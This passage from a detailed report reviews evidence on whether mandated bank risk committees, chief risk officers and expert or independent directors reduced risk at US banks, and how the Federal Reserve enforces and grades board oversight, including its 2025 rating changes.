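| Banks that already had one | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.4 |

The second row suggests that 0.6 of the 1.0 fall in the first row would have happened anyway, perhaps because a crisis had ended. That leaves 0.4 as the effect of the committee. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

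Regression discontinuity uses the threshold more directly, by comparing banks just above and just below it. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like a bank with $9 billion, but under the 2010 law only the larger one needed a committee. If risk varies smoothly with size except for a sudden drop at $10 billion, the requirement probably caused the drop. The method works only if there are many banks near the threshold and no other rule starts at the same size.

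### Which banks had to change

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to 2005–2015 data on 94 listed American banks. Fifty-two of the banks had more than $10 billion in assets both in 2010 and in June 2014, when the Federal Reserve measured their size for the new rule. When the Act passed, 38 of these 52 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. Of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold for a CRO, 19 already had one and four did not.

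Balasubramanyan and colleagues compare the 14 banks with the 38, and the four with the 19. Banks had until 2015 to comply, so the study leaves out the years between the Act and each bank's compliance. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, the "before" period ends in 2010 and the "after" period starts in 2013.

The study used one measure that counted any risk committee and another that counted only those that stood alone, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly. It counted anyone with the word "risk" in their job title as a CRO. Public filings did not show whether the CRO reported to the board, so the study tests whether appointing a CRO reduced risk, but not whether direct board access did.

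### What happened to risk

The main measure of risk was volatility, or how widely a bank's daily share returns varied over the year. Volatility fell from 2.9 to 1.6 percent at banks that already had a committee, and from 2.6 to 1.7 percent at banks that had to add one. The drop was sharp in both groups, but slightly smaller at the banks that had to add a committee.

The next table shows the estimated effects after adjusting for size, capital, profitability and other differences. Each figure is a percentage of the median bank's risk, with an approximate 95 percent margin of error in brackets, calculated from the paper's rounded results. Negative numbers mean less risk. The default probability is Moody's estimate for the coming year.

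| | Any risk committee | Committee meeting the three conditions | CRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | +6 (−9 to +20) | −6 (−20 to +9) | +23 (+10 to +37) |
| Tail risk | +11 (−11 to +33) | −8 (−32 to +15) | +28 (+12 to +43) |
| Default probability | −29 (−59 to +1) | −54 (−102 to −6) | +27 (−39 to +94) |

The estimated effects of risk committees on volatility and tail risk are positive or negative depending on the definition used, and none is distinguishable from zero. Balasubramanyan and colleagues find a relative increase in volatility at the four banks that had to appoint a CRO, but only when they include 2008 and 2009. The increase would fit Pernell and colleagues' finding that banks bought more complex derivatives after appointing CROs. However, volatility had risen more in the crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards, and the four banks seemed to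 have become riskier by comparison.

The default probabilities are the study's best evidence that committees helped. With the crisis years left out, adding a committee was associated with a default probability 0.235 percentage points lower, more than half the median of about 0.41 percent, and the estimate is clearly significant. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that this effect also disappears without those years, but the estimate does not support that conclusion. The committees may not have caused the drop, because the banks that added them started out about 0.23 points higher than the others and may simply have fallen to the others' level.

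The regression discontinuity test compared banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. It found no significant drop in volatility at the $10 billion threshold, but it had only about 70 yearly observations. For committees that met the three conditions, the margin of error runs from a fall in volatility of more than half to a rise of about a third, so the test is weak evidence either way. Only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold, too few to test the CRO requirement.

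Banks' filings to shareholders used the word "risk" about 170 times on average in 2005 and about 320 times by 2015. The increase was similar whether or not the mandate had required a bank to change.

### How the published version differs

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), the published article, reaches the same overall conclusion with more data. The data now run to 2018 and include bad loans as a fifth measure of risk, according to the authors' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In Stulz and colleagues' data, the share of large banks with a risk committee stayed near 70 percent until 2013 and reached 100 percent in 2014. The extra years matter because a bank that complied in 2014 has only one "after" year in the original study.

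Across 120 statistical tests, the mandate was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent, significantly higher risk in 14 percent and no significant change in 83 percent. Chance alone could produce the 3 percent. The 14 percent is harder to attribute to chance, but the tests reuse the same few banks, so one unusual bank could affect many of them. The 83 percent does not prove that the mandate had no effect, because the tests are imprecise and running many of them on the same banks does not fix that.

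The researchers also became more careful in their claims. In 2019 they wrote that their results "strongly indicate" that forcing a committee on a bank does not make it less risky. An August 2022 draft, as summarised in LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), still reported weak evidence that CROs increased risk. The 2024 abstract reports only that they found no evidence of a causal effect, which is as much as the data can support.

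### Why a good committee might not reduce risk

Stulz and colleagues think nobody should have expected risk to fall. In their theory, a board that serves shareholders wants the bank to take the right amount of risk, which may be more than it takes now. They give the example of a trading business with a true daily value-at-risk of $100 million. Without a committee, the directors trust the bank's estimate only to within $25 million either way. Once a committee has examined how the staff produce the number, they trust it to within $10 million. They may then raise the limit because they are surer of the measurement, and the bank would take more risk even though the committee had done its job well.

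A mandate could still reduce risk if chief executives had been blocking committees so they could take more risk. To check, Stulz and colleagues looked at which banks had a committee in 2006. Banks that were larger, more complex or did more trading were more likely to have one. Banks were no less likely to have one when more of their directors had joined after the chief executive took over. This is a crude test of a chief executive's power, since a chief executive can also dominate directors who arrived earlier. In interviews, one committee chair did recall a former chief executive who had been "quite resistant" to the idea.

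They then compared each large bank before and after it added a risk committee, using data from 2003 to 2018. At banks that added one after 2010, annual share price volatility was about 2 percentage points lower, with an uncertainty range from 7 points lower to 3 points higher. Volatility at a typical bank was 20 to 25 percent in 2006, so a worthwhile reduction is possible but unproven. This result adds only limited support to Balasubramanyan and colleagues' findings, because both studies cover many of the same banks in the same years.

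The results for banks that set up committees voluntarily differ between versions of the paper. The December 2021 text reports no significant change in their risk. In the abstract of the later journal article, Stulz and colleagues report that these banks had lower risk, especially if the committee had more expertise, while banks that had to comply with the mandate saw no reduction. Perhaps committees reduce risk only where the board wants one, or perhaps cautious banks are more likely to set one up.

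### What committee chairs said they do

One of the researchers interviewed 19 committee chairs in 2017, including 14 at banks, to find out what happens in the meetings. The interviews averaged more than two hours. The chairs at banks estimated that half of their meeting time went to regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or dealing with the results of the last one. Supervisors sometimes contacted them directly. Some chairs found this useful, while others complained that it took time away from risks they thought more important, or that supervisors wanted them to give management instructions instead of overseeing it.

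The chairs reported few open disagreements with management over risk policy, rating their frequency at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Several explained that management consulted them before proposing anything important, so the committees may have influenced proposals before the meeting. They may also have been too willing to agree. The chairs' confidence that they were getting the right information averaged 4.4 out of 5, but Lehman's directors might have been as confident in 2006, so this rating doesn't show that the information was adequate. One chair checked the CRO's answers by asking the same questions of staff one level below.

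In the journal article, Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees are active monitors and do not merely approve what management proposes. The interviews fit that view, but the chairs interviewed came from only 19 of the 203 firms on the researchers' list. It may be more telling that none of the chairs wanted to return the work to the audit committee, even where the board had set up a risk committee because of the Act.

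### What the 2018 rollback can and cannot show

If the mandate had restrained banks, relaxing it might have made them riskier. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, studied the May 2018 law that loosened the Fed's enhanced standards. Using data from 2015 to early 2020, they compared 20 bank holding companies with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets to 71 with $10 billion to $50 billion.

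Their measure was growth in risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. After the law, quarterly growth at the 20 larger companies rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the others. Average quarterly growth across the sample was about 2.5 percent. The increase came mainly from the riskiest class of assets. Profits rose too, and compliance costs fell. In another version, *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (2022), Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz also found an increase in systemic risk, the danger a bank poses to the rest of the financial system.

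This is good evidence that the package of rules had been restraining banks, but it cannot isolate the effect of the CRO requirement, because Congress relaxed the rules on stress tests, capital planning, liquidity and plans for winding up a failed bank in the same law. Chronopoulos and colleagues list the CRO requirement among the rules the banks no longer had to follow, but the Fed kept it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023).

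The Federal Register's *Prudential standards for large bank holding companies savings and loan holding companies* (2019) shows that the smaller companies, which Chronopoulos and colleagues treated as unaffected, no longer had to have a risk committee. The 20 larger companies took more risk while the Fed's rule still required them to have both a committee and a CRO. The committees and CROs did not prevent the increase, though it might have been bigger without them.

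Chronopoulos and colleagues also found that risk rose less at companies with better governance ratings. Those ratings cover subjects such as executive pay, takeover defences and social responsibility, so they are a poor measure of the risk function. The researchers found that risk rose more at companies that scored higher on separate ratings of shareholder rights. This fits the theory that shareholders may favour more risk when others would bear part of the loss.

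### How much weight the null result can bear

The margins of error rule out large benefits but not moderate ones. A mandatory committee probably did not cut volatility by much more than a fifth, or tail risk by more than about a third. The committee estimates are consistent with the 5 to 11 percent lower tail risk that Ellul and Yerramilli linked to a stronger risk function. For CROs, even the direction of the effect is unclear, because there are only four banks and the estimates depend heavily on the crisis years. Because so few banks changed, the true margins are probably wider than the standard formulas suggest.

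Many of the 38 comparison banks probably created their risk committees during the "before" period, since the share of large banks with one rose from 29 percent in 2005 to 61 percent in 2010 in Stulz and colleagues' data. If committees reduce risk, these new committees caused some of the later fall in risk at the comparison banks, and subtracting that fall from the fall at the other banks would understate the benefit there. Banks that expected the law may also have started to reduce risk in 2009, while Congress was still debating it. Leaving out the years between the Act and compliance does not solve that problem.

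Balasubramanyan and colleagues assume that other new rules introduced at the same time affected both groups equally. But the banks that already had committees tended to be larger and to trade more, so limits on trading and tougher stress tests probably affected them more. That would also hide a benefit from committees. At the $10 billion threshold, the bias instead exaggerates the benefit, because banks above it also had to run their own stress tests, and any drop in risk could have come from either requirement.

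Banks may also have had the right titles but a weak risk function, which researchers would miss if they only counted committees and job titles. *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* (Degl'Innocenti, Zhou and Zhou, 2023), a study of credit risk at complex bank holding companies, suggests that risk functions became weaker and less independent after the Act.

A more serious problem is that the mandate was meant to prevent disasters, and the data contain hardly any. Balasubramanyan and colleagues dropped banks that failed or were taken over, and the years after 2010 were fairly calm. Suppose a risk committee cuts a bank's yearly chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Among 14 banks followed for three years, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the most likely number would be zero either way. Share prices are a poor substitute for data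 on failures, because they leave out the losses of the deposit insurer and other banks.

Finally, the banks whose failure would do the most damage mostly had a committee and a CRO before 2010, so they appear in the study mainly as comparisons. The regression discontinuity test excludes every bank above $17 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested the effect of legally requiring a committee at banks that had none, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether banks that adopt one voluntarily become safer. The legal requirement is closer to what a regulator would impose in an industry where few companies have risk committees.

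## Studies of directors' expertise and independence

One director can be enough to satisfy the Federal Reserve's rule on who sits on a bank's risk committee, because the independent chair can also be the member with risk management experience. The evidence on whether independent or expert directors make banks safer is mixed. One study found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and lost more during it. Another, which counted years of banking experience, found that banks with more experienced directors did better.

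### The test for the chair

The eCFR lists three conditions that the chair must meet. The first is that the chair must not work for the company or have worked for it in the previous three years. Three years is enough time for new managers to settle in, but many commercial property loans last longer, so a retired head of lending could oversee loans he or she approved.

The second condition excludes the immediate family of anyone who is an executive officer or was one in the past three years. It does not cover relatives of other employees, so it would not exclude a director whose daughter trades bonds for the bank.

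Under the third condition, the chair of a listed company's committee must be independent under the SEC's disclosure rules, which rely on the standards of the stock exchange where the shares trade. Those standards generally limit what the company can pay directors and their families, and they prohibit material business relationships. An unlisted company must satisfy the Fed that its chair would meet an exchange's standards.

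The Fed borrowed the securities-law definition for consistency, as it explained in its proposal in the Federal Register (2012). As a result, all three conditions test whether a director is independent of management, not of shareholders. Wishnick points out that the usual argument for independent directors is that they make companies more valuable to shareholders. The Fed could have written a different definition, but Congress gave it no power over how banks nominate and elect directors, so it could not, for example, have put a public representative on the committee.

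These conditions apply only to the chair, so an American bank could fill the other seats with its own executives. As the rule is worded, even the chief executive could serve as the experienced member. By contrast, the Basel Committee recommends that most members be independent, and EU law allows only non-executive directors on the risk committees of significant banks. Few American banks could fill a committee with executives, because their boards contain few of them. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) found that independent directors made up 78 percent of the average board in 2008 at the American financial firms it studied.

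### What the Fed considered and dropped

In its 2012 proposal, the Fed asked whether it should require more than one independent director, add its own conditions for independence, or set minimum qualifications for the committee's risk expert. The final rule, which the Fed explained in the Federal Register (2014), did none of these.

Two commenters wanted more independent directors, to give the committee a wider range of experience. Others replied that managers and other insiders could improve the discussion. The Fed kept the minimum at one but encouraged banks to appoint more.

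The Fed also relaxed the test for the expert. The proposal would have required an understanding of risk management at banks, the ability to assess how its principles apply, and experience developing risk practices, measuring risks and testing controls. Several commenters warned that too few people would qualify. The Fed instead required experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures" of large, complex financial firms, reasoning that a capable person might not have done everything on the original list. For listed companies with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, which the rule covered until 2019, the Fed also accepted experience from outside finance.

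Two commenters asked for continuing training in risk management. The Fed supported the idea but thought the benefits of requiring it would not justify the burden. It dropped a proposed requirement for the bank's risk framework to include limits for each business line, after commenters complained that the proposal gave directors work that belonged to managers.

The Fed was firmer about the committee's workload. One commenter wanted banks to be able to combine their risk and finance committees, and the Fed refused because overseeing a complex bank's risks takes "significant knowledge, experience, and time". It also expects all members to understand the principles of risk management, and expects banks that pose more danger to the financial system to have more members with a deeper understanding. A bank can meet the written rule without meeting these expectations.

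Most of the changes made the committee easier to fill. When the Fed explained them, it discussed the supply of candidates and the burden on banks, but not research on whether experts make banks safer, even though Minton and colleagues had circulated their results in 2010.

### Four difficult candidates

| Candidate | Could chair the committee? | Could be the experienced member? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of trading who left the bank four years ago | Yes, without other disqualifying ties | Yes, if the job included managing risk |
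| Partner in a fund that owns 8 percent of the bank | Usually | Only with risk experience at a large financial firm |
| Technology executive with no record in finance | Yes | No |
| Former CRO of another large bank who sits on four other boards | Yes | Yes |

A bank's former head of trading who sits on its risk committee will know which of the bank's figures to distrust. But they may have hired the managers the committee now oversees, and may still own many of the bank's shares.

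The fund partner can usually chair the committee because the New York Stock Exchange does not disqualify a director for a shareholding alone, even a large one. The partner would fail the independence test if the fund had a material business relationship with the bank, such as a large loan. A fund partner is well placed to tell a chief executive that a takeover is too expensive, but the fund profits if the bank takes a risk that pays off, while the deposit insurer may bear losses if it fails. An owner with enough votes to choose the board would have the same incentive and much more influence.

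If a bank's greatest danger is a failed computer migration, a technology executive on the board may be the best person to question management about it. The bank would still need someone else with experience of financial risk, which seems reasonable because technical skill would not help a director judge whether the bank could survive a fall in bond prices.

The former CRO passes both tests easily, because the rule sets no limit on other commitments. Wishnick cites a 2018 article in which Jeremy Kress argued that the risk committee requirements should deal with overcommitted directors. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) argue that directors are much more likely to monitor effectively if they have independence, expertise in the subject, enough time, and motivation. They expect having one director with all four qualities to matter more than the usual measures of a board. If the qualities are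 spread across different directors, the board may have nobody who can do the whole job.

This is a theory rather than a finding, but it exposes a weakness in the Fed's rule. A committee can satisfy the rule with an independent chair who knows little about risk and a risk expert who works for the bank. The chair would then depend on that expert to explain whether the expert's own colleagues were taking too much risk.

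### Financial experts and losses in the crisis

Minton and colleagues studied American commercial banks, savings associations and a few investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Their sample covered 2003 to 2008 and included 193 to 322 firms a year. They counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked at a financial firm, held a finance job at another company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Retired people could qualify through their former jobs. Only about a quarter of independent directors were experts by this definition, and more than a fifth of the firms had none. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among its 12 independent directors at the start of the crisis.

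The firms' share prices fell by an average of 40 percent in 2007 and 2008. Firms with a share of experts one standard deviation higher lost about 5 percentage points more, on average. In the full sample, this link was no longer statistically significant after Minton and colleagues adjusted for property lending, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits. It remained significant among the larger half of the firms, those with more than about $3 billion in assets.

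Suppose two of these larger firms each have eight independent directors and are otherwise alike, but one has two more experts. The estimates imply that shares in the firm with more experts would have returned about 12 percentage points less over the two years, or about 9 points less with the full adjustments. The 9-point estimate comes from only 91 firms, and given its margin of error, the gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points.

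The experts' firms also looked riskier before the crisis. Their share prices were more volatile, and the larger banks among them had lower Tier 1 capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses first. They had not lent more against property. Across the full sample, firms with more experts had better stock returns in 2006, so investors seem to have been happy with the extra risk while returns were good.

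Minton and colleagues (2011) suggested two explanations. Financial experts with a duty to shareholders may favour more risk because they understand that shareholders keep whatever is left after a bank has paid its debts, or they may be more comfortable with complex instruments. The low capital ratios fit the first explanation particularly well, since a bank with less capital can earn a higher return for shareholders without making unusual investments. In the published article, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton and colleagues reject a third possibility, that powerful chief executives chose experts who would approve their plans.

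None of this proves that the experts caused the risk. Banks chose their own directors, and boards changed too little from year to year for Minton and colleagues to compare each bank with itself over time.

Fernandes and Fich (2009) found nearly the opposite in 398 American banks. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better stock returns in the crisis, were less likely to fail and received less bailout money. Their shares also did better when Bear Stearns and Lehman collapsed.

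The two studies may conflict mainly because they defined expertise differently, though they also used different banks and adjustments. According to Minton and colleagues, Fernandes and Fich used directors' average years of banking experience. Minton and colleagues would count the finance chief of a supermarket chain as an expert, but that person would add no years of banking experience to Fernandes and Fich's measure. Only 12 percent of Minton and colleagues' experts were commercial bankers, while about a third held finance jobs at non-financial companies. The Fed requires experience at a large financial firm, which is closer to Fernandes and Fich's measure, but neither study directly tests the Fed's rule because neither measured experience of managing risk.

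German evidence is less favourable to experts. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no traded shares, so pressure to raise a share price can't explain the extra risk.

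### Independent and shareholder-friendly boards

Independence looks better than expertise in Minton and colleagues' data. Firms with a larger share of independent directors had less volatile share prices, although the link was weak among the larger firms. Minton and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Pathan found that American bank holding companies with more independent boards were less risky between 1997 and 2004, and Faleye and Krishnan found that banks with such boards lent less to high-risk borrowers.

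But firms with more independent boards were also more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's 2008 rescue fund. These firms may have been in worse trouble, their directors may have taken cheap capital when the government offered it, or officials may have preferred to support firms with respectable boards.

International studies give less support to the view that good governance reduces risk. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, examined the stock returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. Their journal article, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse than others, had not been less risky before the crisis, and cut their lending more. In slides on this research, Stulz (2012) added that these banks had a lower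 distance to default in 2006, meaning a smaller fall in asset values would have left them unable to pay their debts. He therefore asked why Congress had put governance measures in the Dodd-Frank Act.

One answer is that boards can serve people other than shareholders. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. They attribute this partly to these firms raising more capital from investors during the crisis. New shares dilute existing shareholders but make lenders safer. If that is right, some of the boards that look worst by stock returns were doing what a bank supervisor would want. Erkens and colleagues linked heavier risk-taking before the crisis to a different group, firms in which large investment institutions owned more of the shares.

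### Whether experts challenge management or share its outlook

A director who has worked in an industry should find it easier to spot a weak argument from management. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* calls this the "expert monitor" hypothesis and examines it at large American companies from 2000 to 2007. But the study left out financial firms because they are regulated, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2016).

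Minton and colleagues also cite research in which companies with more financial experts on their boards had to correct their published accounts less often, which is good evidence that experts catch mistakes. Shareholders, lenders and the public all want accurate accounts, so a director who finds an error does not have to choose between them. But their interests can conflict over a proposal to run a bank with less capital. An expert will understand such a proposal better than a layman, and may see more clearly that shareholders stand to gain.

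Wishnick accepts that experience can help a director challenge management, but worries that people who gain it in risk management also adopt the focus on profitable risk that Pernell and colleagues described among CROs. A committee member with that background may question how managers measured a risk but not whether the bank should take it.

Minton and colleagues' results for larger American banks fit this concern, but Fernandes and Fich's do not. The conflicting results are a reason to doubt that adding people with finance careers is enough to make a committee safer. They don't justify preferring directors who can't follow the discussion, since those directors would have to rely on management's account of the risks.

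The Fed could look for skill in people whose careers gave them a different outlook, such as former bank examiners. It is unclear whether they qualify under the rule's present wording, which asks for experience in identifying, assessing and managing risks. An examiner may have spent twenty years identifying and assessing risks at large banks, but has never managed them.

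## What supervisors asked of boards and what they enforced

In the third quarter of 2025, almost half of the large financial companies that the Federal Reserve grades did not count as "well managed". Yet in more than a decade under its risk committee rules, the Fed had taken public enforcement action against only three institutions over committee oversight of financial risk. Supervisors put most of their pressure on boards in private, so the public record shows only part of it. Since late 2025, the Fed has relaxed its grading and told examiners to concentrate on threats to a bank's finances.

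### What the Fed expects of an effective board

Regulation YY lists a risk committee's duties but offers little help in judging whether directors carry them out well. In February 2021 the Fed issued guidance on that question, usually called SR 21-3. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) applies to American holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, but not to the American holding companies of foreign banks. It describes five attributes of an effective board:

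- It sets a clear and consistent direction for the firm's strategy and risk appetite.
- It tells senior managers what information it needs.
- It oversees senior managers and holds them accountable.
- It supports the independence and standing of the risk function and internal audit.
- It keeps capable members and a suitable committee structure.

The Fed also wanted to stop giving directors work that belonged to managers. Its guidance treats most daily and operational decisions as senior management's responsibility. The Fed also reviewed its older letters to banks, and *SR 21-4 / CA 21-2* identified 27 that it might revise or eliminate. Some asked directors to do things outside their core job, and others did not clearly separate directors' duties from management's. Some of the committee chairs interviewed in 2017 had complained of this confusion. The Fed revised 12 letters and made nine inactive,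 according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021). The drawback is that directors with fewer prescribed tasks can more easily treat a dangerous decision as management's business.

The guidance matters mainly because examiners use its five attributes when they grade a company's governance, as Debevoise's *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021) explains. The Fed does not appear to have withdrawn the guidance, since the grading system in force since January 2026 still covers board effectiveness and Wishnick cites the guidance as current.

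### What banks wrote into charters and pay

Outsiders can't see what examiners tell a risk committee, but they can read its charter. Wishnick read 16 charters and found that six mention safety or soundness, in terms that vary a good deal. JPMorgan Chase's committee must try to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks, and must not put the parent company's interests ahead of the banks' in a way that endangers them. A director could cite that clause to oppose a large dividend from a weakened bank to its parent. The charters of Truist, U.S. Bancorp and Charles Schwab also give directors fairly broad grounds to resist management.

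Of the other two charters, Morgan Stanley's mentions safety and soundness only in connection with executives' pay, and BMO's refers to the soundness of the bank's "risk culture" rather than of the bank itself. Wishnick did not test whether banks with stronger charters took less risk, and 16 banks would be too few to tell.

Each bank paid its directors' basic pay in the same mix of cash and shares, whether or not they sat on the risk committee. This gives no sign that banks wanted the committee to be more cautious than the rest of the board. In 2023 shares made up half of basic pay at TD and almost four-fifths at Goldman Sachs. Chairing the risk committee usually earned the same extra cash as chairing the audit committee, but at Morgan Stanley it earned $10,000 more.

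In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told regulators to prohibit incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial companies. Regulators proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but finalized none. The Fed did not join the 2024 proposal, and Jerome Powell, then its chair, said he did not understand the problem the proposal was supposed to solve.

### How the Fed grades large companies

Since 2018 the Fed has had a separate rating system for large financial institutions, the LFI rating. It covers bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, most savings and loan holding companies of that size, and foreign banks' American holding companies with at least $50 billion. Examiners grade each company separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The governance grade covers the board, the management of business lines, the risk function and internal audit. A serious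 weakness in a single important business line can be enough for a low grade.

These grades help determine whether a company has the legal status of "well managed". If a company and its banks are well managed and have enough capital, it can buy certain financial firms without the Fed's prior approval. A company that loses the status may have to postpone or drop an acquisition. The table shows how each grade affects the status, using the Fed's definitions in the Federal Register (2025).

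| Grade | Meaning | Consequence before 16 January 2026 | Consequence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | Remaining problems are unlikely to threaten the company's soundness | Company keeps its status | The same |
| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Material weaknesses could threaten its soundness if it does not fix them in time | Company keeps its status but must fix the weaknesses | The same |
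| Deficient-1 | Weaknesses put its future soundness at significant risk, and fixing them usually takes a material change | One such grade costs the company its status, and the Fed presumes it will take enforcement action | Two such grades cost the company its status, and the Fed decides on enforcement case by case |
| Deficient-2 | Weaknesses threaten its soundness now or have already made it unsound | One such grade costs the company its status, and the Fed presumes it will take enforcement action | The same, with a strong presumption of formal action |

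In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 companies in the rating system lacked "well managed" status. Seven of them had a single Deficient-1 grade, and the other ten had either two or more Deficient-1 grades or a Deficient-2. The number of companies without the status rose until early 2024, with a sharp increase in 2023, and then fell somewhat.

The Federal Register notice does not show how many of these companies fell short on governance. Governance was probably a common reason, because few of them can have been short of capital. In the second quarter of 2025, their average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets was about 3 percentage points higher than that of the well managed companies. But the capital grade also covers planning, so a company with plenty of capital can still get a low grade.

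Losing "well managed" status may have slowed these companies' growth. Their assets grew by about 3.5 percent in the year before they lost it and by about 1.1 percent in the year after. Companies that kept it throughout grew by about 6.7 percent a year. These figures are the best public evidence that the grades affected companies, but they do not show that losing the status caused the slowdown. The Fed acknowledges that the problems behind the low grade, or the work of fixing them, could also have slowed growth.

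### The orders against Citigroup and Deutsche Bank

The Fed can also take public enforcement action against a bank or an individual director for breaking a rule or for an "unsafe or unsound practice", which courts have defined as imprudent conduct that could create an abnormal risk of loss. The Fed could therefore act against a director who had approved a reckless bet, even if the committee had held every required meeting.

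Wishnick found that since 2014 the Fed had acted against only Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and UBS over committee oversight of financial risk. The UBS case concerned losses at Credit Suisse before UBS took it over. The count excludes cases about mistreatment of customers, such as the Fed's 2018 order against Wells Fargo. The Fed took no enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) or its directors.

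Citigroup had neglected its computer systems for years. Poor data weakened its risk controls, and its failures included mistakenly paying about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. In October 2020 the Fed issued an order over Citigroup's risk management and the board's oversight of it. The Fed cited the risk committee's duties under Regulation YY but did not directly fault the committee. In July 2024 it fined Citigroup about $60 million, a small sum for a company with $2.4 trillion in assets, because Citigroup had still not made the required improvements.

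In October 2020, the OCC and the Fed issued orders on the same day over the same problems at Citigroup. The OCC's order, against Citigroup's national bank, listed specific unsafe or unsound practices. According to Wishnick, the Fed's orders against Citigroup discussed the processes the company had to repair and named no such practices.

Deutsche Bank's case concerned model risk, the danger that staff will rely on a model that gives wrong answers. In July 2023 the bank signed a written agreement with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to improve how it managed this risk. The agreement again dealt with processes and did not identify any particular decision as unsafe. The Fed took a separate action at the same time over the bank's anti-money-laundering controls.

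Wishnick concludes that the Fed mostly enforces good procedure and rarely tells a committee that it allowed too much risk. The public orders support this, with the partial exception of the UBS order, which identified specific unsafe practices at Credit Suisse. But faults in procedure can be serious. A bank with unreliable data may not know it has exceeded a risk limit. The small number of orders understates how much the Fed did, because it privately gave low grades to many more companies.

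### Why one low grade no longer costs a company its status

In November 2025 the Fed's Board of Governors decided that a company could have one Deficient-1 grade and still count as well managed, as long as its other two grades were satisfactory. It also dropped its presumption that a Deficient-1 grade would lead to enforcement action. Governor Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's supervision until early that year, dissented.

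Based on ratings from the third quarter of 2025, all seven holding companies with a single Deficient-1 would pass the new test. Only three would fully regain the status, because the other four had low ratings at their banks or, for foreign groups, in other parts of their American operations.

The majority argued that a company with one such weakness is usually strong enough overall to operate safely. A single low grade does not decide the overall result in any of the Fed's other rating systems. The majority also cited large banks' strong capital and their results in the 2025 stress test, and thought it odd that so many financially strong companies were receiving failing ratings. It expected the change to help companies grow and to free examiners for more serious problems. It accepted that companies might take slightly more risk and have slightly less reason to fix a single weakness quickly.

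Critics who wrote to the Fed thought it was discarding useful warnings. Some cited research by regulators in which supervisory ratings predicted banks' future performance better than financial measures alone. One argued that poor governance is an early sign of wider trouble. Several pointed out that SVB's parent company would have counted as well managed under the new test. The Fed replied that SVB's failure involved much more than whether its parent counted as well managed.

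Some critics also objected on legal grounds. By statute, a company that receives a management rating must have a satisfactory one to count as well managed, and these critics said the governance grade was effectively a management rating. The Fed answered that each of the three grades covers part of management, so none of them is the management rating.

The majority's argument from capital is weak. Capital measures the loss a company could absorb today, while a governance grade is partly a forecast of how it will handle future problems. A company that can't make acquisitions may also build up capital because it has fewer ways to spend it.

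But the old system had problems too. If nearly half of all companies fail a test, either the test is too strict or the penalty is too mild to make them improve. Although the Fed presumed that a Deficient-1 rating would lead to enforcement action, it had not always taken any. One critic noted that it had never revoked a company's right to conduct the wider range of financial business open to well managed groups.

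### The turn to material financial risk

The new test was part of a broader change under Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025. In October 2025 the heads of the supervision staff issued a statement of operating principles for examiners. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced it in April 2026. Examiners must now prioritize material financial risks and not focus too much on procedures and paperwork that do not threaten a bank's soundness.

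The principles limit when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank correct a problem. If examiners base the demand on a threat to the bank's soundness, the problem must create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or have already caused such harm. For enforcement action over an unsafe practice, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", which means substantially higher than significant. The vice chair can allow exceptions. Examiners can still mention lesser problems, but only as non-binding observations.

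Suppose examiners find that a risk committee has raised the limit on property lending three times in a year without asking why the bank keeps exceeding it. To demand a correction, they need enough evidence to plausibly estimate the likelihood and size of a loss. While property prices are rising, that estimate may be too low to support a demand, leaving examiners with only an observation, which the bank can ignore. Once prices fall, the estimate will be higher, but the bank will already have made the loans. The standard therefore works better when a bank is visibly short of cash or capital than when its board has stopped asking questions.

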